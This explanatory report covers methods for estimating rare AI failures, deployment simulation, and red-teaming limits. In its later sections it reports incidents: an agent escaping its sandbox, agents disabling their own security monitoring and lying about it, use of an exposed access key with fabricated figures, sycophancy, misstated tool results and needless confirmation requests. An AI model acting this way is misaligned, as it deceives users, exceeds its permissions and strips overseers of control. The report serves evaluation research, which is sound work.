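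Summerfield and colleagues see a similar problem in the story that GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker hired through TaskRabbit would solve a test meant to keep out bots. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had browsed the web for the model. Summerfield and colleagues want fewer anecdotes and more control conditions, such as running the same scenario without the feature that supposedly causes the behaviour.

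Selected examples are still useful, but much depends on how testers describe them. Testers who write "The agent locks out its managers" imply that it does so habitually. If they instead write "The agent locked out its manager in 12 of 20 runs of one scenario, which we chose from 300," readers can see how much searching was needed to find the example.

### What to disclose

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models. Companies that sign it agree to give regulators at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, along with any transcripts that materially affect their understanding of a risk. Random samples let readers compare a striking transcript with normal ones, but five samples can easily miss rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 20, there is a 77% chance that five random runs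 will all look normal.

Organisations have reputational reasons to disclose less, as Ren and colleagues point out, and publishing some prompts would help attackers. Feffer and colleagues suggest that testers who can't publish their instructions should at least describe features such as their length, examples and definitions of harm. Whether the search was for jailbreaks or natural prompts, a report should include:

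- the exact model, its settings, and any filters around it
- the instructions for the human testers or the attacker model
- the requests or behaviours tested, and the rule that makes an answer a failure
- the number of inputs and answers tried, and how the testers chose the ones they reported
- the failure rate on new answers and new wordings, including the attempts that didn't fail
- the judge's error rates for each target model and each attack
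- the evidence that the situation could arise, if the report makes a claim about real use
- a random sample of transcripts alongside the selected ones

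## Estimating how often a rare failure will occur

If testers sample *N* of a model's answers and find no failures, they have reasonable evidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/*N*, but not that it is zero. If the true rate is *f*, the chance that all *N* samples are clean is (1 − *f*)^*N*, which drops to 5% when *f* is about 3/*N*. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that with 100,000 samples, testers have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if the true rate is about 0.003%. At that rate, a service with 10 million conversations a day would still have about 300 failures a day.

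A million samples give testers a 10% chance of seeing a once-in-10-million failure. To raise that chance to 95%, they would need 30 million samples. At that scale, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce about 3,000 false alarms alongside about three real failures.

Most tests also record only whether one answer to each query was harmful. A query that got a safe answer may still have had a 1-in-50 chance of getting a harmful one. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly harmful requests to several small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

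### Three ways to measure the risk

Jones and colleagues use these hidden differences between queries to forecast failures that testers haven't yet seen. They start with the elicitation probability of each query *x*, written p(*x*), and define three measures of the risk from *n* queries:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them, max p(*x*ᵢ).
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
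- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer if the model answers each query once, 1 − Π(1 − p(*x*ᵢ)).

Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can differ greatly. If 100,000 queries each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of drawing a bad answer, the worst-query risk is 0.001% and no query comes near a 50% threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63%. The aggregate risk would be the same if one query had a 63% chance and the other 99,999 had none. A developer could then fix the model's response to that query, whereas the first case offers no single query to target.

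Once aggregate risk is close to 100%, it also gives little information about how many failures to expect. To estimate that number, developers need the sum of the elicitation probabilities, which in the first case is 1 for 100,000 queries and 100 for 10 million.

### Extending a line from the worst queries

Suppose testers have measured the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 queries and want to predict the highest probability among 100,000. They need the level that only one query in 100,000 reaches, which their sample is too small to contain. Jones and colleagues estimate this level from how quickly the probabilities rise among the worst queries in the sample.

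They first convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

using natural logarithms. A higher p gives a higher ψ, and every value of ψ corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1, so a forecast can never exceed 100%.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that among the highest scores

log S(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

where *a* is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. If Q is the score that one query in *n* exceeds, then S(Q) = 1/*n*, which gives

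−log *n* = *a*Q + *b*

Q = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*

The corresponding probability is exp(−exp(−Q)). Jones and colleagues print the formula for Q with a minus sign before *b*, but the plus sign follows from their equation for the line. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) also uses a plus sign.

The line has a simple consequence. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, ψ rises by a fixed amount, so −log p shrinks by a fixed proportion. Suppose the top 1% of queries in a test have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.0001, and the top 0.1% of at least 0.001. Then −log p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a reduction of a quarter. The forecast applies the same reduction to each further factor of ten:

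| Number of queries | −log p for the worst one | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5.4% (forecast) |

If the probability kept rising tenfold with each tenfold increase in queries, it would reach 10% for the worst of 100,000 queries and 100% for the worst of a million.

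The further the line is extended, the more a small measurement error changes the forecast. If the top 0.1% had reached only 0.0005 in this example, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about 0.6% instead of 2.1%. Because each line is fitted to only ten points, the forecast can depend heavily on which queries happen to be in the test.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, log S is close to a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues argue that elicitation scores are of this type only by a loose analogy with how language models improve during training, and the success of the forecasts is better evidence.

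### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments concerned misuse. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries meant to elicit information about making or handling it. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models from which Anthropic had trained them. The researchers split the queries into small test sets and large sets that stood in for deployment, then checked each forecast against the large set.

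Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the query-set sizes tested, the share was 72%.

The researchers compared their method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so depends mostly on typical queries. They report the average errors as powers of ten, and the table shows them as factors.

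| Forecast | Line through the highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, misuse | 50 | 250 |
| Behaviour frequency, misuse | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Aggregate risk, misuse | 20 | 320 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned actions | 11 | 13,000 |

The line is clearly better than the baseline, but an average error of a factor of 50 seems hard to reconcile with 72% of forecasts being within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A developer who relies on a single forecast can't tell whether it is within a factor of ten.

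The direction of the error also matters, because a forecast that is too low can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, while the baseline underestimated it in 72%.

In most of these experiments, the researchers saved computing time by calculating only the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word within it. A model can give the same information in many other sentences, so the true chance of a harmful answer may be much higher.

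The researchers checked the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku by sampling 100 to 500 answers per query and looking for the key word anywhere in each answer. The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, though the largest set had 10,000 queries. When no test query drew the key word more than half the time but some later query did, the forecast had predicted this in 75% of cases.

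The experiments on misaligned actions are closer to ordinary use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants with various personalities in fields such as sales, medicine and education. The researchers then gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, and measured how likely it was to choose the misaligned answer under each system prompt. The forecast of the highest probability was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. For questions where no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely choice, the forecast was off by 14 points and the baseline by 18. When the researchers averaged over groups of ten questions, the forecast had little or no advantage over the baseline.

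Nobody in these scenarios was trying to make the model misbehave, but an AI model wrote all the system prompts, and choosing an option in a quiz isn't the same as taking an action. The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase, and the experiments provide no direct evidence that the line stays straight that far.

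### Measuring small probabilities with fewer samples

The method needs accurate elicitation probabilities for the worst test queries, and measuring these can take many samples. If a query draws a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, 500 samples have only a 5% chance of including one. Angell and colleagues can estimate probabilities of about that size from 500 samples. They alter the target model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily, sample from the altered model, and correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a case. This correction uses the same ratio of probabilities as the propensity bound. Their method requires access to the model's weights.

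Angell and colleagues also had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around refusals. Rewording one request about spreading xenophobia raised the chance that the open model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be very far from the failure rate when many people ask for the same thing in different words.

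They then used a random 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst of the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. But each request had 25 versions, so nearly every request had versions in both groups. The result shows that the method can forecast responses to new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than forecasting responses to new requests.

### The same kind of queries

Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and the deployment queries come from the same distribution. In their misuse experiments, an AI model was instructed to write questions that would draw out dangerous information, so a forecast for 90,000 queries covers 90,000 more questions from that model under those instructions. The forecast doesn't cover questions from chemistry students, and it only partly covers real attackers, because they change their approach when a request fails.

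The same limit applies to forecasts of attackers' success. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an attack's results from 100 tries to predict how many harmful requests it will get a model to comply with within 1,000 tries. The predictions were off by under 2 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simple baseline. Such forecasts are useful to a developer worried about persistent attackers, but Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted values are specific to the chosen requests and attack, and may change if the requests do.

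An adversarial forecast also leaves out how often people send such prompts. If one in 10,000 jailbreaks of a certain kind works reliably, and one query in a million is a jailbreak of that kind, only one query in 10 billion is a jailbreak that works reliably. That figure still excludes every other cause of the same failure, including innocent questions, which might cause it far more often.

Changing the source of the prompts can greatly change an estimate. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) built random 40-token prompts, each from a single model's vocabulary, and measured how often they led a target model to write at least 20,000 tokens. For one Nemotron model, the rate was 54.5% with prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.93% with prompts built from a small Qwen model's. Both rates can be correct because they describe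 different sets of prompts. Eshra and colleagues say that neither kind of estimate is a rate for real deployment.

A developer forecasting failures in ordinary use should therefore start from a random sample of ordinary queries, though the forecast can still be wrong. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the line on WildChat prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. They drew the test and deployment prompts from the same collection, yet the forecast was too low for all eleven models.

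One possible reason is that the scores don't follow a straight line. Another is that a small sample can lack a rare but dangerous kind of query. Suppose one query in 50,000 is of a kind that usually makes the model fail. A test of 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of including at least one, while a deployment of 90,000 has an 83% chance. If the test includes none, the scores of the other queries may fit a straight line perfectly without revealing the problem.

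Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, the training reduced the squared forecast error about sixtyfold and made the worst failures less likely. Only developers who can retrain the model and already know which failure they want to predict can use this method.

Testers can also look for rare failures directly by oversampling risky queries, as long as they know how much they have oversampled. Suppose one query in 1,000 is about medicines. A tester draws 100,000 real queries about medicines and finds 50 dangerous answers, a rate of 0.05%. Dangerous answers about medicines then occur in about one of every 2 million queries overall. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) automates this approach by learning which inputs tend to fail, sampling more of them and correcting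 for the oversampling. This method can estimate error rates of 0.01% to 0.1% with a standard error of about 1% of the estimate.

This correction works because the tester knows how common the oversampled queries are. A search over categories can identify risky types of query, which the tester can then count in real traffic. Jailbreak searches usually don't allow this, because they select prompts for their effect on the model without recording how likely users are to send them.

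## Checking test results against real use

Testers can check the accuracy of a forecast of failures only after people are using the model and someone counts the failures. Outsiders can rarely count them because the conversations are private, but AI companies can. In June 2026, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI published a comparison of forecasts from deployment simulation with outcomes for the company's GPT-5 models.

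### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Choose users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have an AI model search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has noticed before.
4. Write a judge's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, then stop changing them. The share of replies in which the judge finds that misbehaviour is the forecast.
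5. After release, have the same judge read real conversations with the new model, and compare the two rates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 releases. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of forbidden content, such as hate or encouraging users to depend on the chatbot emotionally. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done.

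The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, so those for GPT-5.4 are better evidence. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They improved the simulation and registered a new set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

### The comparison with challenging prompts

OpenAI already tested new models on what it calls challenging prompts, which are real conversations that had led earlier models to misbehave. It publishes the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. Williams and colleagues used these results as a rival forecast. Both forecasts started from real user messages, but the challenging prompts were selected because they had caused failures. The comparison is therefore a direct test of whether prompts selected this way predict what happens in deployment.

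The challenging prompts exaggerate how often failures occur. GPT-5 gave hateful replies to 11.7% of the prompts meant to test for hate, but only about 11 of every 100,000 replies in real use were hateful, a rate about a thousand times lower. The prompts could still be useful for forecasting if failure rates in testing and in real use rose and fell together.

To check this, the researchers looked at the 13 cases across the three newer releases in which the real rate of a type of forbidden content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them. The challenging prompts did so in 7, about as often as guessing would.

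The gap is partly due to the extremism category. No model gave a bad reply to any of the challenging prompts about extremism, so those prompts predicted no change for any of the three releases, while the real rate changed each time. In the other 10 cases, the challenging prompts were right 7 times and the simulation 9 times. The extremism misses still count against the challenging prompts, but adding harder prompts might fix them. The other misses are more worrying. Help with violent crime became less common in real use with both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, but more common on the challenging prompts.

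Even when test results correctly predicted whether a failure rate would rise or fall, they could be far off on the size of the change. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the rate of hateful replies fell by a factor of 7.6 on the challenging prompts and 2.1 in real use. One possible reason is that developers train new models to avoid known failures, so the models improve more on prompts that trigger those failures than on everything else users send.

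Selecting prompts that beat an old model also makes the new one look better by comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test with jailbreaks that attacker models had designed to work on earlier GPT models, and notes that those earlier models should therefore be expected to score lower. It also warns that error rates on challenging prompts don't represent average traffic.

Williams and colleagues tried to correct for the exaggeration. For each category, they fitted a line through the results of the three earlier models,

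log *q* = α log *x* + β

where *x* is the failure rate on the challenging prompts and *q* is the rate in real use. They then used the line to convert GPT-5.4's results. This worked badly for non-violent crime. GPT-5.4 gave no bad replies to those challenging prompts, so the line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 real replies. The actual figure was 11.4, and the simulation had predicted 12.0.

The simulation's forecast was closer to the actual outcomes than the converted results were in six of nine categories. Its advantage on the main score was just statistically significant (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat this as confirmation because they had corrected an error in the other forecast after seeing the outcomes.

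The study didn't test computed strings or invented scenarios. Both are probably even further from ordinary use than the challenging prompts, but the results don't show how well either would predict changes between models.

### Where the forecasts failed

The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts as rates per 100,000 replies. In calculator hacking, the model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for something.

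| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts would have been very useful to a developer. The last three got the direction wrong, and the one for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21.

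Forecasts like the first two were more typical. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. But many rates hardly change from one release to the next, so a developer could get fairly close by assuming each rate would stay the same. The researchers had predicted that the simulation would beat this assumption for GPT-5.4, but it didn't. Although the simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

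The score measures how improbable the real outcome was according to the forecast. If the judge finds *K* failures in *N* replies and the forecast rate is *p*, the score is

−(1/*N*) [ *K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*) ]

and lower is better. Common behaviours have the most influence on the average. The poor forecast for fabricated facts, the most common behaviour, was enough to turn a small overall advantage for the simulation into a small disadvantage. The team had also originally recorded GPT-5.2's rate for that behaviour as 74 instead of 267.7. Before they corrected this, the result had looked better for the simulation (p = 0.20).

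Williams and colleagues found that the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. This is an advantage, because large changes matter most to developers. But nobody knows before release which behaviours will change, so a developer who sees a forecast of a large fall, as with calculator hacking, can't be sure whether the behaviour will become rarer or the simulation is wrong.

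To find out what caused the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Since these contained the messages that GPT-5.4's users had sent, any remaining error had to come from the simulation. The simulation turned out to cause most of the large errors. With a perfect copy of ChatGPT's environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers mainly suspect that they ran the model through different software from ChatGPT's, and they say they have since fixed this. If they are right, future forecasts should be much better, but another blind test is needed to confirm it.

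Calculator hacking is also the best example of a problem that replay can reveal. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an automated search of the replayed conversations would have revealed it before release. Nobody had written a test for it. The old conversations contained no examples of it, but they included the kinds of questions that led GPT-5.1 to do it.

### Using public conversations instead

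Outside researchers can replay conversations from WildChat, a public dataset, instead of ChatGPT's private logs. When Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.44, up from 1.75 with the private logs.

Sheahan and Carroll, two of the same researchers, examined the WildChat forecasts for five OpenAI models in more detail and found that 95% were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that occurs once in 100 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but not to tell whether a new model is slightly safer than the last.

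For six behaviours connected with agents, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background, Sheahan and Carroll report forecast errors about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight misalignment behaviours, which include those six, so the two figures must come from different calculations. A large gap is unsurprising because about two thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

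Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning, which can show that the model knew a statement was false. Hiding the reasoning from the judge raised the average error for the misalignment behaviours only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

### Two very different tests with nearly the same ranking

A test that predicts rates badly may still show which models are safer. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They then compared the resulting ranking with a published ranking from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool. Eleven models appeared in both.

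The rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.973, where 1 means identical order. For *n* models, if *d* is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings, the correlation is

1 − 6 Σ*d*² / ( *n*(*n*² − 1) )

With 11 models, a rank correlation of 0.973 means that the squared differences in rank add up to 6. The two tests also agreed on which model was better in 53 of the 55 possible pairs. If there were no ties, eight models had the same rank in both tests, two differed by one place, and one differed by two places.

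This is surprising because Petri's scenarios are designed to bring out deception, sabotage and other serious misbehaviour, while most WildChat conversations are ordinary. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. One is that models have a general level of safety that affects both their everyday replies and their behaviour when the stakes are high. If so, ordinary questions can reveal something about a model's tendency to sabotage, and artificial tests can reveal something about its everyday failures.

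The other explanation is that Petri's overall score mostly reflects common failures, such as making things up or complying too readily, even in scenarios meant to test for something worse. In that case, the agreement is weak evidence about rare, serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. Petri's judge scores many behaviours separately, so researchers could compare the WildChat ranking with Petri's rankings for only the serious ones. If the rankings still matched, the first explanation would become more likely.

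Neither ranking was compared with how all 11 models behave in real use, since no company has the others' logs. Sheahan and Carroll could make that comparison only for OpenAI's models. When they ranked five of them separately for each behaviour, the average correlation between the WildChat ranking and the ranking from real use was 0.57. Ranking similar models on a single behaviour is harder than ranking models from several companies on overall safety, but developers often need to do it before a release. The challenging prompts did poorly at a similar task.

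The published Petri chart didn't name every model, so the researchers inferred some names from release dates. They worried that GPT-5.4, the judge, might favour OpenAI's models, but the models' ranking barely changed when they used o3, another OpenAI model, instead.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

Failures that appeared only after release provide another way to check pre-release tests. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

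The update had passed OpenAI's usual tests, and the small number of real users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good results, a decision it later called wrong. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users.

A jailbreak search would almost certainly have missed the sycophancy, because users weren't asking for anything the model should refuse. A realistic search could have found it if someone had told the judge to look for flattery or bad advice. Replaying old conversations would have produced plenty of sycophantic replies, since the behaviour was common, but the judge would still have had to recognise them as a problem. The trial with real users was more realistic than any simulation, but it missed the sycophancy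 because OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the replies.

A judge that looks for unhappy users could make the same mistake, because flattery may improve a user's mood. OpenAI has since described using AI judges to find conversations in which the user's mood worsens, then checking whether the model caused it. This can still reveal failures that nobody has thought to name.

Some harm from sycophancy also builds up over many conversations. Deployment simulation generates only one new reply, so it can't show how a user changes after a month of flattery.

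### OpenAI's agents in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for long periods. While a limited number of employees were using it, the model misbehaved in ways that the company's pre-release tests had missed, and OpenAI suspended access. In one task, the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark it was working on asked for results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

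The model's escape would have been hard to predict with replay, because the model used a weakness that it had to discover, and an AI model simulating the environment is unlikely to reproduce a weakness that nobody knows about. A realistic search would have needed to run the model for hours in a faithful copy of the real environment.

OpenAI built new tests from the failures it had found, and reports that improving the model's results on those tests also made the model safer in real use. So tests based on selected failures can help developers fix a model even if they are poor predictors of how it will behave in real use.

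In September 2026, OpenAI published six more reports. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes an unreleased model that was asked for a list of large lakes. It had the right answer, but its instructions required a source it could cite from the browser, so it put its file online without asking. Another model, answering a routine question about earnings in a California county, used someone's exposed access key without permission and made up the figures when it still couldn't get them.

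The requests in these examples were ordinary, and nobody wanted the model to misbehave. A search using realistic tasks, each with one requirement the agent can't properly meet, would have had a good chance of finding both failures. Replay could also have found them, but only if the sample included such requests and the simulated tools created the same obstacles.

The two October incidents happened during OpenAI's own coding work. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent, told not to send messages while it searched Slack, took this as a reason to turn off alerts to the security team. While moving a program, the other agent removed its monitoring to match an example, then falsely told the user that it hadn't. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-6.1 Sol and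 GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation.

OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent removing its monitor a month later doesn't contradict this result, because Astra still received some flags. A behaviour that never appeared in 54,000 tasks could also still occur about once in 18,000.

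Replay works well for incidents like these because they began with routine work. But the simulation has to include the alerts and monitoring code, and the judge has to check whether the agent changed them. A tester who builds a small artificial project may leave out the alerts and monitoring code because they are unrelated to the task.

In the best-known agent incident of the year, OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the incident arose during internal security tests rather than from users' requests, with reduced safeguards and mostly on tasks that no model had solved.

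These reports can't be used to calculate how often agents misbehave. OpenAI itself warned that they are individual cases and don't measure frequency, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. The public record also depends on which companies publish, and on what they notice and when. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that leaves out tests designed to bring out misbehaviour, lists 24 incidents from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI didn't discover or disclose two cases it rated as critical until months after they happened.

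### What replay misses

Replay can't include uses that don't exist yet, such as the new jobs people will give a model that can work for days. The study also left out some existing uses, because its ChatGPT sample excluded business accounts, software that connects to the models directly, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models.

The same judge counts failures before and after release, so its mistakes can go unnoticed. If it misses half of all deceptive replies in both counts, the forecast can look perfect even though the true rate is twice the forecast. The judge relies on the model's written reasoning to detect some kinds of deception. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning.

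The method also can't measure rare catastrophes. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Behaviour just below that limit could still occur nearly 5,000 times in a billion messages. That would hardly matter if the model were needlessly asking for confirmation, but giving real help with a biological weapon even once could be a disaster.

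Replay is poorly suited to testing determined attackers because they react to the model's answers. The logs contain real jailbreak attempts, but people wrote them for an older model. If the new model refuses, a replay ends there, whereas a real attacker would rephrase the request or try something else. After release, attackers will look for whatever works on the new model, which may not be in the logs. OpenAI therefore still uses red-teaming alongside deployment simulation. For Astra, it ran automated attackers that adapted over several messages, and counted the model as successful only if it resisted every attempt they were allowed.
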